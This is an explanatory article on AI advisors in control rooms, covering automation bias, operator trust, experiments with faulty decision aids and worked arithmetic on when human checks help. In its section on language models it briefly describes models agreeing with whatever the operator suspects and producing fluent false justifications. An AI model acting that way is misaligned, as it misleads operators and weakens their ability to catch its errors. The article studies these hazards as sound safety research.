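# AI advice in the control room: interface design, operator judgement and the catching of machine errors

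## What does an AI advisor do in a control room, and what is left to the operator?

In a control room, a small crew runs a large industrial process, such as a power station, an electricity grid or a refinery, mostly without seeing it. The crew follows the process through instruments and acts on it through switches, on-screen controls and calls to colleagues elsewhere. The human-system interface, or simply the interface, is the set of displays, alarms, controls and procedures that connects the crew to the process. An AI advisor is a recent addition to the interface. It is software that shows operators a diagnosis, a prediction or a recommended action but does not itself act on the plant. The operator still makes the decision and must spot advice that is wrong.

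### The crew, the alarms and the clock

Crews differ by industry. In an American nuclear plant, licensed reactor operators work the panels, a senior operator directs them and takes them through the written procedures, and a shift manager is responsible for the whole plant. Other operators walk the buildings, turn valves by hand and report what they find. A refinery uses fewer people. One console operator may look after a whole process unit, with field operators in contact by radio. Grid operators watch power flows and voltages over an entire region, switch lines remotely and telephone power stations.

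The displays show flows, levels, temperatures and pressures as numbers, trend lines or piping diagrams. An alarm goes off when one of these values crosses a preset limit. A single fault can push many values over their limits within moments, so alarms tend to arrive in bulk, most of them consequences of the first. Bye, writing from the Halden project in Norway, which studies people and technology in nuclear plants, notes in *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026) that alarm floods have troubled the process industries for decades. He adds that operators often read alarms as a pattern to get an overview of the plant. Some alarms are just noise. The Romanian refiner Rompetrol Rafinare used software from the supplier Emerson to target nuisance alarms and cut its alarm volume by more than 95%, according to Automation World's *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%*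 (2026). The figure comes from a supplier's success story, but it gives a rough idea of how many alarms could be removed.

Nuclear crews have written procedures for most serious upsets, with steps such as "check this level, and if it is below a given value, go to step 12". NS Energy describes one computerised version, an online system that monitors the relevant plant data, guides the user step by step and identifies the recommended course of action, so that board operators manage systems more than they handle equipment.

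Operators do all this under time pressure. In *Staying Ahead of the Curve*, an article for a US Department of Energy research programme, Menser (2024) argues that the greatest danger they face is falling behind events because their jobs involve so many small tasks.

### A leak in the charging system

Idaho National Laboratory has demonstrated an advisor using a leak scenario in a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type. The leak is outside the containment building, in the chemical and volume control system, or charging system, which draws water out of the reactor's cooling circuit, cleans it and pumps it back. Argonne National Laboratory's *Diagnosis of fast-acting faults* explains that this system maintains the water level in the pressuriser (the vessel that sets the circuit's pressure) and the flow of water to the seals of the main coolant pumps. Unless the crew deals with the leak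 very quickly, they have to trip the reactor (shut it down at once), according to the Idaho laboratory's report *Human Factors and Technical Considerations for a Computerized Operator Support System Prototype*.

Without an advisor, an operator has to infer the leak from scattered signs. In a simplified case, more water leaves the charging pumps than reaches the reactor, the level in the tank that feeds the pumps falls, a drain sump fills, and the reading on a radiation monitor in one room may rise. Each sign alone could have an innocent cause. A flow meter that has drifted, for example, produces the same mismatch without a leak.

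An AI advisor on the panel might mark one section of the piping diagram as leaking and propose a valve to close. Correct advice saves the crew minutes and may keep the reactor on line. But if the advice is wrong, closing the valve may cut off water that the reactor or its pump seals need while the real leak continues.

### Four stages of work

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, supplied the vocabulary that most of this field uses for dividing work between people and machines. They split the work into four stages, and at each stage a system can sit anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. A plant can therefore be highly automated at one stage and hardly at all at the next. Applied to the leak, the stages look like this:

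| Stage | The work in the leak | Who does it when there is an AI advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reading flows, tank levels and radiation monitors; hearing from the field | Instruments feed both the advisor and the ordinary displays |
| Analysing it | Working out that water is escaping, and from which section | The advisor names a section; the operator may or may not work it out as well |
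| Choosing an action | Closing a valve, or tripping the reactor | The advisor proposes; the operator accepts or refuses |
| Carrying it out | Closing the valve and watching whether the levels recover | The operator |

An AI advisor helps to analyse information and choose an action. In practice, choosing an action can be very close to carrying it out. The Idaho prototype puts controls on the same screens as the information about the leak, so an operator who agrees with the advice may need only one touch to act on it.

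The scheme is good for showing where a machine fits in the work, but it is less clear how well it predicts what people will do with the machine. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex plants, agree with an earlier critic that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions differ from real-life observations.

Parasuraman and colleagues remark that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace some of it, which nobody in this literature seems to dispute. An operator who would have searched for the leak now has to judge an answer that something else has produced. This affects both situation awareness and workload, which researchers try to measure. Situation awareness is knowing what the plant is doing, why, and what it will do next. An operator who traces the leak by hand learns most of this along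 the way, but one who only reads the advisor's answer may be unsure why the plant is behaving as it is. Workload is the demand that tasks place on an operator's time and attention, relative to what the operator has available. The advisor removes some searching and adds some checking, so whether workload rises or falls overall has to be measured case by case.

AI advice can lead operators to make two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice although contrary evidence was available. For example, an operator closes a valve as the advisor proposed while the reading on a radiation monitor in a different room is rising. An omission error is missing a problem because the advisor did not report it, such as when its diagram shows no fault and nobody asks why the level in the feed tank keeps falling.

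### Where the advice comes from

AI advisors that look alike on screen can work very differently, and these differences affect how they go wrong and what an operator could check.

Alarm prediction software learns from a plant's records what the readings look like in normal running or before trouble, and warns the operator when current readings start to look suspicious. In September 2026, the Texas company ControlRooms launched a product whose models learn how thousands of process variables normally behave together and flag departures before conventional alarms go off (Chemical Online, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*). Such a warning does not necessarily identify a cause, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether it was correct. If the operator acts on it and no alarm follows, the action may have prevented the alarm, or the alarm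 might not have occurred anyway.

Model-based fault diagnosis starts from the engineering of the plant. The Idaho advisor uses PRO-AID, a diagnostic program that dates back to the 1990s at Argonne National Laboratory. The program periodically samples the sensors and compares their trends with those seen in steady running. When it finds an anomaly, Argonne explains, it looks for a cause by relating possible faults to the sensor trends and the connections between components. For the leak, a simple version of the argument would be that water enters a stretch of pipe faster than it leaves, while the neighbouring stretches balance. Richard Vilim, who leads the Argonne work, told Menser that the program "reasons just like an operator would reason" and that it almost doubles the number of process variables available. An operator can in principle trace such an argument back to the readings. The obvious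 risks are that a sensor is faulty or that the plant no longer matches its model. Argonne claims on its PRO-AID page that the current version recalibrates itself during operation and keeps working through sensor failures.

A third approach, learned action recommendation, uses records of what operators did in the past instead of a physical model. Honeywell, a large supplier of control systems, and the oil company Chevron announced such a system in October 2024. It would search past data for patterns of alarms and for the operator actions that returned the process to normal, according to Digital Refining's *Honeywell and Chevron collaborate on AI-assisted solutions for refining processes*. The trade column *AI advances take safety to new heights* in BIC Magazine describes the planned result as specific, guided actions in response to alarms. This should suit upsets that happen every few weeks,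 but it looks much less promising for the charging leak, which a given reactor may never have had. A system trained on past responses could also learn the operators' bad habits along with their good ones.

Another kind of advisor, the language-model assistant, answers questions typed in plain English, usually by searching documents and composing a reply. Bye argues that engineers can to some extent validate ordinary machine-learning software to give the same output for the same input, but that a language model can always hallucinate, or produce a fluent but false statement. An AI engineer may be satisfied with correct answers 94% of the time, but nuclear process control deals with failure rates of around one in a million. Bye leaves open whether a language model in the control room should present final diagnoses or only help the crew explore possible causes. The choice seems to matter a good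 deal, since an operator given a list of possible causes is at least prompted to check them.

Argonne has combined these approaches by attaching a language model to PRO-AID to turn its technical diagnoses into readable text. The language model in such a hybrid could misstate a correct physics-based diagnosis, and an operator who reads only the text would not know.

### What is in service in late 2026

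Refineries are furthest along in adopting AI advisors. Honeywell (2026) announced the commercial launch of its Experion Operations Assistant on 19 March, after pilots at Chevron and the French oil company TotalEnergies. Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant* reports that the pilots ran in live operation and that the product works alongside existing control-room systems instead of replacing them. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) relays that predictions came an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarms. Honeywell (2025) had earlier given an average of 12 minutes, over five forecast events, for one unit at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas.

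These are all the vendor's own figures, and five events is very few. Honeywell's Port Arthur announcement also left out how many warnings were false and how many alarms occurred without a warning. An operator would want both numbers before deciding how much to trust a warning.

Companies offered nearly all 94 American nuclear reactors a way to bring AI into their operations this year, and most accepted, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of an October 2026 report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The tools the plants adopted largely help with paperwork. The most prominent is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which the Californian company Atomic Canyon (2026) developed with three industry bodies and opened to the whole North American fleet in August after a six-month pilot. It answers questions from industry documents, with citations, and finds reports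 of similar past events at other plants. Neither function reads a plant's live instruments or operates its equipment. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make decisions about running a plant in the short or the long term, IT之家 reports.

Advisors for reactor operators are not yet in use. In an August announcement with the simulator company GSE Solutions, Nuclearn, a competitor of Atomic Canyon, lists AI-assisted decision support for operators among the things it will build using data from training simulators, but gives no date for it (Nuclearn, 2026). The Idaho advisor is older. *A computerized operator support system prototype* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2014) describes a version that already combined digital alarms, on-screen procedures and piping diagrams with a module that recommends actions. Operators from the Palo Verde plant in Arizona have since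 tried a later version in a simulator. But in 2024 Menser still described loading it onto a power plant's computer for a test as "the next logical step", and Vilim said the main hurdle was showing regulators that it would not distract operators.

AZoM reported in July 2026 that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services were developing AI tools for grid operators and testing the tools in the laboratory's own operations centre. They hope to limit hallucination by combining machine learning with explicit knowledge of how electricity flows. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes federal funding for such tools through the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission. PJM, which coordinates the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, already uses AI for office work, reviewing applications for new grid connections. Its chief strategy officer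 wrote on 19 October that autonomous operation was not being considered and that operator discretion was "more important than ever" (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*).

### What stays with the operator

Office and control-room tools are less distinct than their product categories suggest. Bye proposes to classify a system by who uses its output and for what. Engineers who search old event reports at their desks have time to think about the answer. Connecting the same search tool to a live advisory system turns its output into control-room advice, with all the safety questions that raises. NIVA's next module, for troubleshooting, is due for a pilot later this year. Whether it remains an office tool will depend on who uses it and when.

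Bye expects people to remain in safety-related operations around the clock, because some design assumptions will always prove wrong. He also expects their work to shift from manual operation towards monitoring and review, and he asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight". Automatic shutdown systems still back up the crew, so a bad recommendation does not directly cause an accident.

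In the charging leak, the operator still has to decide within minutes whether the leak is in the section the advisor named, what harm closing the valve would do if the advisor is wrong, and when to stop deliberating and trip the reactor. Rechecking the flow readings that the advisor used may not help much, because if a meter has failed, the operator will see the same wrong reading. The sump level, the radiation monitors and, most slowly, a colleague sent to look at the pipe provide better evidence.

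## How does advice on the screen change what an operator decides?

Evidence that could expose wrong advice about the charging leak helps only if the operator looks at it and takes it in. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied what people do with a machine's answer, mostly with older automation such as cockpit aids. Two terms recur in this research. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Complacency is checking a machine less often than its actual reliability warrants.

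### When the advisor marks the wrong pipe

Suppose the advisor marks section B of the piping as leaking when the leak is in section A. The mark is meant to direct attention, so the operator looks at B first, spends the first minutes on its flow meters, and may never check the radiation monitor near A. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, describe the same effect in people who search texts and images with AI help and who, as they tire, look only at what the AI has highlighted.

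The advice also gives the operator a first hypothesis, and people tend to fit later evidence to a hypothesis they already hold. If the monitor near A starts to rise, an operator with no diagnosis in mind would probably suspect A. One who already blames B could decide that air is carrying contamination between the rooms, or that the monitor is faulty. Both explanations are plausible, so the operator may not notice anything going wrong. Psychologists call the pull of an initial suggestion anchoring. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that people working with AI anchor more when they have less time to decide.

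When an answer is on the screen from the start, checking it begins to feel optional. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a loop that could make this worse over time. Each correct diagnosis from the machine raises the operator's trust, and higher trust leads to less checking. As long as the machine keeps being right, skipping checks does no harm, so the habit grows.

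Checking also competes with other work. During the leak, the operator has to watch the pressuriser level, follow the procedure and decide whether to trip the reactor. On the Idaho prototype, agreeing with the advice may take one touch, while disputing it could mean radioing a field operator and waiting for a reply. Skipping a check can be reasonable if the advisor is almost never wrong and a mistaken valve closure is easy to reverse, since checking everything would waste time needed for other tasks. Complacency is therefore hard to measure, because researchers first have to work out how much checking would have been right.

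### Complacency and automation bias as one problem of attention

Researchers originally studied complacency in people who monitor an automatic process and automation bias in people who receive advice. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap because both come largely from where people put their attention. A complacent monitor stops looking at the process, while a biased user of advice accepts the diagnosis without looking at the readings. Both have shifted their attention from the raw data to something else, often another task that seems more urgent.

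In their account, how far attention shifts depends on the person, the situation and the machine. For the leak, these factors could be how readily the operator trusts machines in general, how much else is going on, and how often the advisor has been right before. No single factor would determine the shift by itself, since a trusting operator may still check thoroughly on a quiet shift and a sceptical one may not have time to check.

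The account covers most kinds of automation bias but leaves one out. An operator might look at the radiation monitor, understand that it contradicts the advisor, and still decide that the advisor is more likely to be right. This operator paid attention but weighed the evidence badly, so directing them to the right display would not help. To distinguish this error from a failure of attention, an experimenter needs to know what people looked at before they decided.

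### Two experiments with an aid that fails

Manzey and colleagues recorded this in a microworld, a simplified computer simulation, of a space capsule's life-support system. The system ran by itself until a valve leaked, blocked or stuck, or a sensor failed. Participants then had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected subsystem by hand during the one-minute repair. Tank levels, flows and history graphs stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, and each then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer could log every check. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level once a minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

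The aid was older automation, with failures planned by the experimenters. Its three versions differed in their degree of automation, meaning how much of the noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting the machine did. The first two match an AI advisor as defined here. The third also acted on the system, but only after the participant agreed.

The 56 participants in the first experiment were engineering students, in groups of 14. They trained for a day and passed a test on the faults. The experimenters told the aided groups that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. After an unaided block, these groups worked through three 40-minute blocks of six faults each, and the aid diagnosed all 18 correctly. It then misdiagnosed one further fault.

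| Version of the aid | What it did | Participants who got the last fault wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Named the fault | 6 of 14 (42.9%) followed the aid |
| Diagnosis and advice | Named the fault and listed the actions to take | 7 of 14 (50%) followed the aid |
| Diagnosis, advice and action | Also carried out the actions once the participant confirmed | 5 of 14 (35.7%) followed the aid |
| No aid | Nothing | 1 of 14 (7.1%) misdiagnosed the fault |

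The differences between the three versions were not statistically significant. In all, 18 of 42 aided participants made a commission error on a fault that nearly everyone without an aid got right.

The aid was still useful overall. Aided participants diagnosed almost all of the other faults correctly, compared with about 91% for the group without an aid. On those averages, a participant without the aid misdiagnosed roughly 1.7 faults out of 19, and an aided one about 0.4. Aided participants also reported a lower workload. The experiment did not measure how serious each mistake was, which would also matter in a plant.

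Most of the 18 had kept checking. Aided participants opened 93.5% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and this share did not fall from block to block. They checked somewhat less when checking was harder, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough but 91.1% when they also had to test the system by intervening in it. People whose aid carried out the repair were the most likely to skip these tests. They also accepted diagnoses faster, in 20.9 seconds on average compared with more than 28 in the other two groups, even though all three groups received the same diagnoses.

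Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The people who caught the error differed from them mainly in spending longer on each reading once the numbers stopped fitting the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right.

### Looking without seeing

A second experiment, with 88 engineering students and only the most automated version of the aid, examined what such people had taken in. The experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, then asked which readings the participant had checked and what those readings had shown.

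Eleven participants followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not checked everything they needed to. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level when it had actually been much lower. Only one of the 11 knew about all the contrary evidence and followed the aid anyway, and he could give no clear reason. Among the 77 who caught the error, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

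Across the two experiments, 13 people followed wrong advice after an incomplete check and 16 after a complete one. Manzey and colleagues attribute most of the complete-check cases to "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people went through the routine of checking but no longer paid attention to it. The results broadly support the 2010 account, since only one person in the second experiment clearly saw the contradiction and dismissed it.

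The nitrogen result can be read another way, though. The wrong diagnosis implied a standard flow, so the three participants remembered the value they would have seen if the aid had been right. Perhaps they did not attend to the number and filled in the expected value afterwards, or perhaps the diagnosis affected how they read it. Manzey and colleagues think a misreading is unlikely, because they had trained the participants well and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. It is hard to conclude more from three people.

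A log of which displays a control room operator opened would not show whether a check had worked. An operator could call up the sump level and the radiation monitor, so that the log showed a complete check, and still close the wrong valve.

### What one failure taught the participants

The second experiment also varied participants' earlier experience with the aid. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. In both halves, it then gave some participants 5 correct diagnoses and others 20 before the wrong one at the end.

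| Experience with the aid | Followed the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | After 20 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing an early failure made people much less likely to follow the final wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 people who had seen one, 2 followed the diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. In the longer sessions, they also checked 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others.

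The number of correct diagnoses in a row made no significant difference to how many errors people made. This is weak evidence against the idea that an advisor's success makes operators careless, which would predict more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5. But the groups were small, and the sessions lasted hours, whereas operators would work with an advisor for years.

None of these percentages should be applied to a real plant. In two earlier studies by the same research group, which used similar tasks, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one and 75% did in the other. The catch rate, the share of wrong advice that people recognise as wrong and do not follow, therefore ranged from about 25% to 79% even between similar studies.

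### Trust, too much and too little

Perhaps the participants who followed the aid simply trusted it too much. Trust does matter, but it explains less than one might expect.

*Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) is a review written for Idaho National Laboratory with language models at nuclear plants in mind. One of the two models it draws on, by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. That trust can rest on the machine's past performance, the process by which it works, or the purpose it was built for. An operator might trust PRO-AID, the physics-based diagnostic program, because of its process, since the operator can follow an argument about water entering and leaving a pipe without knowing the program's record. With alarm prediction software,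 the operator may have only past performance to judge by.

Hoff and Bashir distinguish three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust machines. Situational trust varies with factors such as workload, task difficulty and the operator's self-confidence. Learned trust starts with what the operator has heard about the system and changes with use.

An operator who trusts an advisor too much will tend to follow bad advice. One who trusts it too little will make wrong overrides, or rejections of correct advice, and lose the minutes the advisor could have saved. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give a military example of a wrong override. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme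 stress, rejected that identification.

People seem to lose trust faster than they gain it. In the second microworld experiment, one wrong diagnosis sharply lowered trust ratings, and Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct ones to make up for it. Participants who had seen an early failure slowly came to trust the aid again, but they kept checking it almost completely. A plant that surveyed its operators about trust would therefore not necessarily learn how well they check.

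The Idaho review found 41 relevant papers. Of these, 21 discussed how trustworthy the system is, nine its performance, six the risk that users perceive and five the skill of the operator. It also takes up a formula by Stanton and Jensen for the trust T of a user u in a system s in a context a:

T(u, s, a) = f(UTP(u), PST(u, s, a))

UTP is the user's own potential to trust, and PST is how trustworthy the system seems to that user in that context. Nobody has established the function f, so for now the formula only classifies the influences on trust and can't predict anything. Yamani and colleagues suggest describing the system by a weighted sum of six attributes, including truthfulness, safety and privacy, but the weights are still unknown. A sum seems wrong for a control room because good marks for privacy could make up for poor marks for truthfulness.

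The findings on risk are mixed. In some studies the review cites, people in risky situations relied on automation more. In others they trusted and used it less, or became more accurate but spent longer verifying its answers. The charging leak is both risky and urgent, so these results are of little use for predicting what a crew would do. According to the review, no one has yet studied the particular risks of nuclear operation in connection with trust in language models.

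### What language models add

Older aids tended to give short, fixed messages, whereas a language model can generate a justification for a wrong answer. Asked about the leak, it might name section B and cite the rising sump level as confirmation, when that sump collects water from somewhere else. Kahn and colleagues remark that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs instead of obvious failures. In the microworld, the people who caught the wrong diagnosis were those who slowed down when something did not fit. A fluent explanation that seems to account for every reading gives an operator less reason to slow down.

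Yamani and colleagues point out that an operator who misses a hallucination may draw the wrong conclusion about the plant, but that spotting it may also lead the operator to trust the system less afterwards, even when it is right. They discuss reducing hallucination through retrieval, in which the model consults outside documents such as incident reports before it answers, but warn that too much retrieved material can hide the important message.

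Another difficulty is that a language model's confidence, whether expressed in numbers or in tone, may not match its accuracy. If a model were well calibrated, about 90% of the diagnoses it gave with 90% confidence would be correct. A confident tone may discourage checking even if the operator never sees a number. The Idaho team has begun to test colour-coding a model's confidence, but the colours can help only if that confidence tracks accuracy. For a leak this rare, it is hard to see where the cases needed to check this would come from.

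Language models also tend to agree with the person using them. An operator who suspects section A might type, "Could the rising radiation reading mean that the leak is in A?" and get a paragraph explaining why it could. If the operator had asked about B instead, the answer might have supported B. The operator would then think that two sources agreed when there was only one. PRO-AID's diagnosis avoids this problem because it is based on sensor readings and not on what the operator suspects, but a language model placed on top of PRO-AID could bring the problem back.

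These last two hazards are familiar from ordinary chatbots, but how much they would affect a trained crew during a plant upset is still guesswork.

### Does the bias carry over to experts?

Most of the experiments so far used students, and licensed operators may behave differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, but that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

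In one of the larger experiments it cites, by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people checked figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The experimenters had prepared the suggestions themselves and randomly varied three things: whether the first three of ten suggestions were right or wrong, whether participants who flagged an error also had to correct it, and whether good work earned a bonus. A week earlier, the same people had answered a seemingly unrelated survey about their attitudes to AI.

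Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. Disagreeing meant extra work for them, as it would for an operator who had to send someone to look at a pipe. Attitude was the strongest predictor of performance. People sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably, and those favourable to automation relied on it too much. Nobody can assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ in some other way, such as being more careful in general. The bonus had no consistent effect.

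The best argument that experts do better comes from Ziadeh and Knoche, who compared studies of AI-assisted analysis that had reached opposite conclusions. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, but their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the pattern is more useful than the numbers. Five of the studies that found bias recruited online crowd workers who had no stake in the tasks. Two recruited people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their real work. In the other three, experts did realistic tasks, and the evidence of bias was much weaker. All four studies that found no bias also gave experts tasks that suited them.

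Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported bias comes from participants with no incentive to review the AI's answers properly. This is plausible, although a bonus made no difference in the study by Beck and colleagues, which counts slightly against it. A small payment may be a poor substitute for professional responsibility. Alternatively, experts may do better simply because they know the subject and can tell when an answer is wrong. In that case, motivation would matter less, and their advantage might disappear with an unfamiliar fault.

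*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors and crowd workers who made tutoring decisions with AI help, and found that the tutors had an advantage, but not a large one. When the AI showed only a label and the label was wrong, the over-reliance rate was 66.0% for tutors and 75.5% for crowd workers. Some participants would have made the same mistake unaided, but people who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on those questions. When the AI gave only its reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

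Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. The experimenters then showed them a right or wrong recommendation, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The cadets changed theirs 14% of the time and the public 23%. The researchers conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and trust algorithms more appropriately. They suggest that military education may be part of the reason, but say they cannot prove it.

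The cadets' advantage may have been mostly skill at recognising aircraft, and this problem with the comparison matters for control rooms too. In the practice rounds the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is about what guessing would achieve with two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The two groups scored almost the same on a general measure of trust in AI, 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public. The rates of 14% and 23% also mix good advice with bad, so they do not show by themselves who resisted the bad advice. The surveys were three years apart, in 2022 for the public and 2025 for the cadets.

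Licensed operators have the expertise and the personal stake that seem to help. But an operator can judge a leaking pipe only through instruments, whereas a doctor reviewing an AI's reading of a scan can look at the same scan. Pilots are in a similar position to operators, and evidence from older automation suggests that their expertise did not fully protect them from wrong advice. In a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, summarised by Manzey and colleagues, pilots dealt with ice on either the wings or the tail. Accurate aids helped them considerably. When the aids were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed the advice even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that it did not fit.

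## When does an operator's check make the outcome safer?

How much an aid like the pilots' icing aid helps overall depends partly on how often it is wrong. How much an operator's check helps also depends partly on how often the AI advisor is wrong. A check can stop wrong advice, but it can also stop correct advice, and if the advisor is usually right, there is much more correct advice to stop. The worked examples show how much this matters, using illustrative numbers that do not come from any plant.

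### The break-even ratio

Let e be the probability that the advisor is wrong, c the catch rate, and o the wrong-override rate, meaning the share of correct advice that the operator rejects. Assume for now that an operator who catches an error goes on to do the right thing, and that one who rejects correct advice does the wrong thing. The operator and the advisor together then go wrong with probability

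e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

The left-hand term covers wrong advice that the operator follows, and the right-hand term covers correct advice that the operator rejects. An operator who always did what the advisor proposed would go wrong with probability e. Checking therefore helps only if the sum is smaller than e, which works out as

c/o > (1 − e)/e

Suppose the advisor is wrong 5% of the time, and the operator catches 40% of its errors and rejects 2% of its correct advice. Out of 1,000 pieces of advice, 50 are wrong, and the operator catches 20 of them and follows 30. The operator also rejects 19 of the 950 correct ones. That makes 49 errors, or 4.9%, compared with 5% for the advisor alone. The check reduces errors only slightly because the rate of catching errors is 20 times the rate of rejecting correct advice, just above the break-even ratio of 19.

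Suppose the supplier improves the advisor so that it is wrong only 1% of the time, while the operator behaves as before. The break-even ratio rises to 99. The pair makes about 26 errors in 1,000 cases, fewer than the 49 with the old advisor, but the new advisor alone would make only 10, so the check now adds errors overall. Even an operator who caught every error could reject only about 1% of correct advice and still break even.

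Under these assumptions, checking helps if and only if more than half of the operator's rejections are justified. In the example, 20 of 39 rejections are justified with the weaker advisor, so checking helps, but only 4 of about 24 are justified with the better one, so it doesn't. A plant could try to estimate this fraction from its records of cases where it later learned whether the advice was correct.

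The assumption that operators correct every error they catch is generous. If they corrected only half of them in the 5% example, the pair would make 59 errors in 1,000 cases, more than the advisor alone. The formula also treats c and o as constants, but both can change as people get used to an advisor, so a check that passes the test in an operator's first week could fail it a year later. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, mostly in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

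### When one mistake is worse than the other

Counting errors makes sense only if they do similar harm. Let F be the harm from following wrong advice and R the harm from rejecting correct advice. The condition becomes

c/o > (1 − e)/e × R/F

In the charging leak, closing the wrong valve could be dangerous, whereas rejecting correct advice might only delay the response by a few minutes or cause an avoidable shutdown. If F is ten times R, the break-even ratio for an advisor that is wrong 5% of the time falls from 19 to 1.9, which the operator in the example easily exceeds.

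Rejecting correct advice can also be the more harmful mistake, as when the advisor rightly recommends tripping the reactor and the operator keeps it running. If that does five times as much harm as an unnecessary trip, the ratio rises to 95. It would be better to work out the condition separately for each kind of recommendation than once for the whole advisor.

A safe fallback also helps. An operator who distrusts the advice about the leak can trip the reactor without knowing where the leak is. If the trip does harm T whether or not the distrust was justified, the check makes the outcome safer when c/o > (1 − e)/e × T/(F − T). With F ten times T and e at 5%, c/o must exceed about 2.1. So the check can be worth having even if the operator never finds the right answer, as long as shutting down is much less harmful than acting on the wrong one.

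### Who is right when they disagree

Suppose a leak is in either section A or section B. The advisor picks the right section 95% of the time, and an operator working alone picks it 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 185 of 1,000 cases, and the advisor is right in about 77% of those.

Many organisations would settle such cases with a rule like "the operator has the last word". If operators then always follow their own judgement, the pair is right 85% of the time, no better than the operator alone. Always deferring to the advisor gives 95%. To beat that, the operator has to pick the right side in more than 77% of disagreements. In principle the pair could reach just over 99%, since both are wrong in fewer than 8 cases in 1,000.

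There are good reasons to give the final decision to the person responsible for the plant, but having that authority doesn't help the operator judge when to use it. A disagreement between the operator and the AI is at least a useful warning. In this example, they are right about 99% of the time when they agree, so extra effort, such as sending someone to look at the pipe, is best spent on the cases where they differ. This works only if operators form their own view before the advice can influence them.

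### When both read the same failed sensor

The operator and the AI advisor may not err independently, because in a control room both often rely on the same flow meters and piping drawings.

Suppose a failed sensor makes both the advisor and the operator wrong in 30 of every 1,000 cases, and their other errors remain independent. Overall accuracy stays at 95% for the advisor and 85% for the operator to keep the comparison fair.

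| Cases in 1,000 (illustrative) | Independent errors | Shared sensor failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 807.5 | 832.5 |
| Only the advisor right | 142.5 | 117.5 |
| Only the operator right | 42.5 | 17.5 |
| Both wrong | 7.5 | 32.5 |

The operator and the advisor are each as accurate as before, but the operator is now much less useful as a check. When the advisor is wrong, the operator working alone would have the right answer in only 35% of cases, down from 85%. The two are also wrong more often when they agree, nearly 4% of the time instead of less than 1%.

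The catch rate therefore depends on how well operators perform in the cases where the advisor fails, which may differ from how well they perform overall.

### Checking as signal detection

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, describes how people and machines make yes-or-no judgements from uncertain evidence. The strength of the evidence varies randomly but tends to be greater when a signal is present. The observer says yes when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference between the average strength of the evidence with and without a signal, measured in standard deviations. An observer who lowers the threshold catches more signals but raises more false alarms. This doesn't change d′, which increases only with better evidence or more skill.

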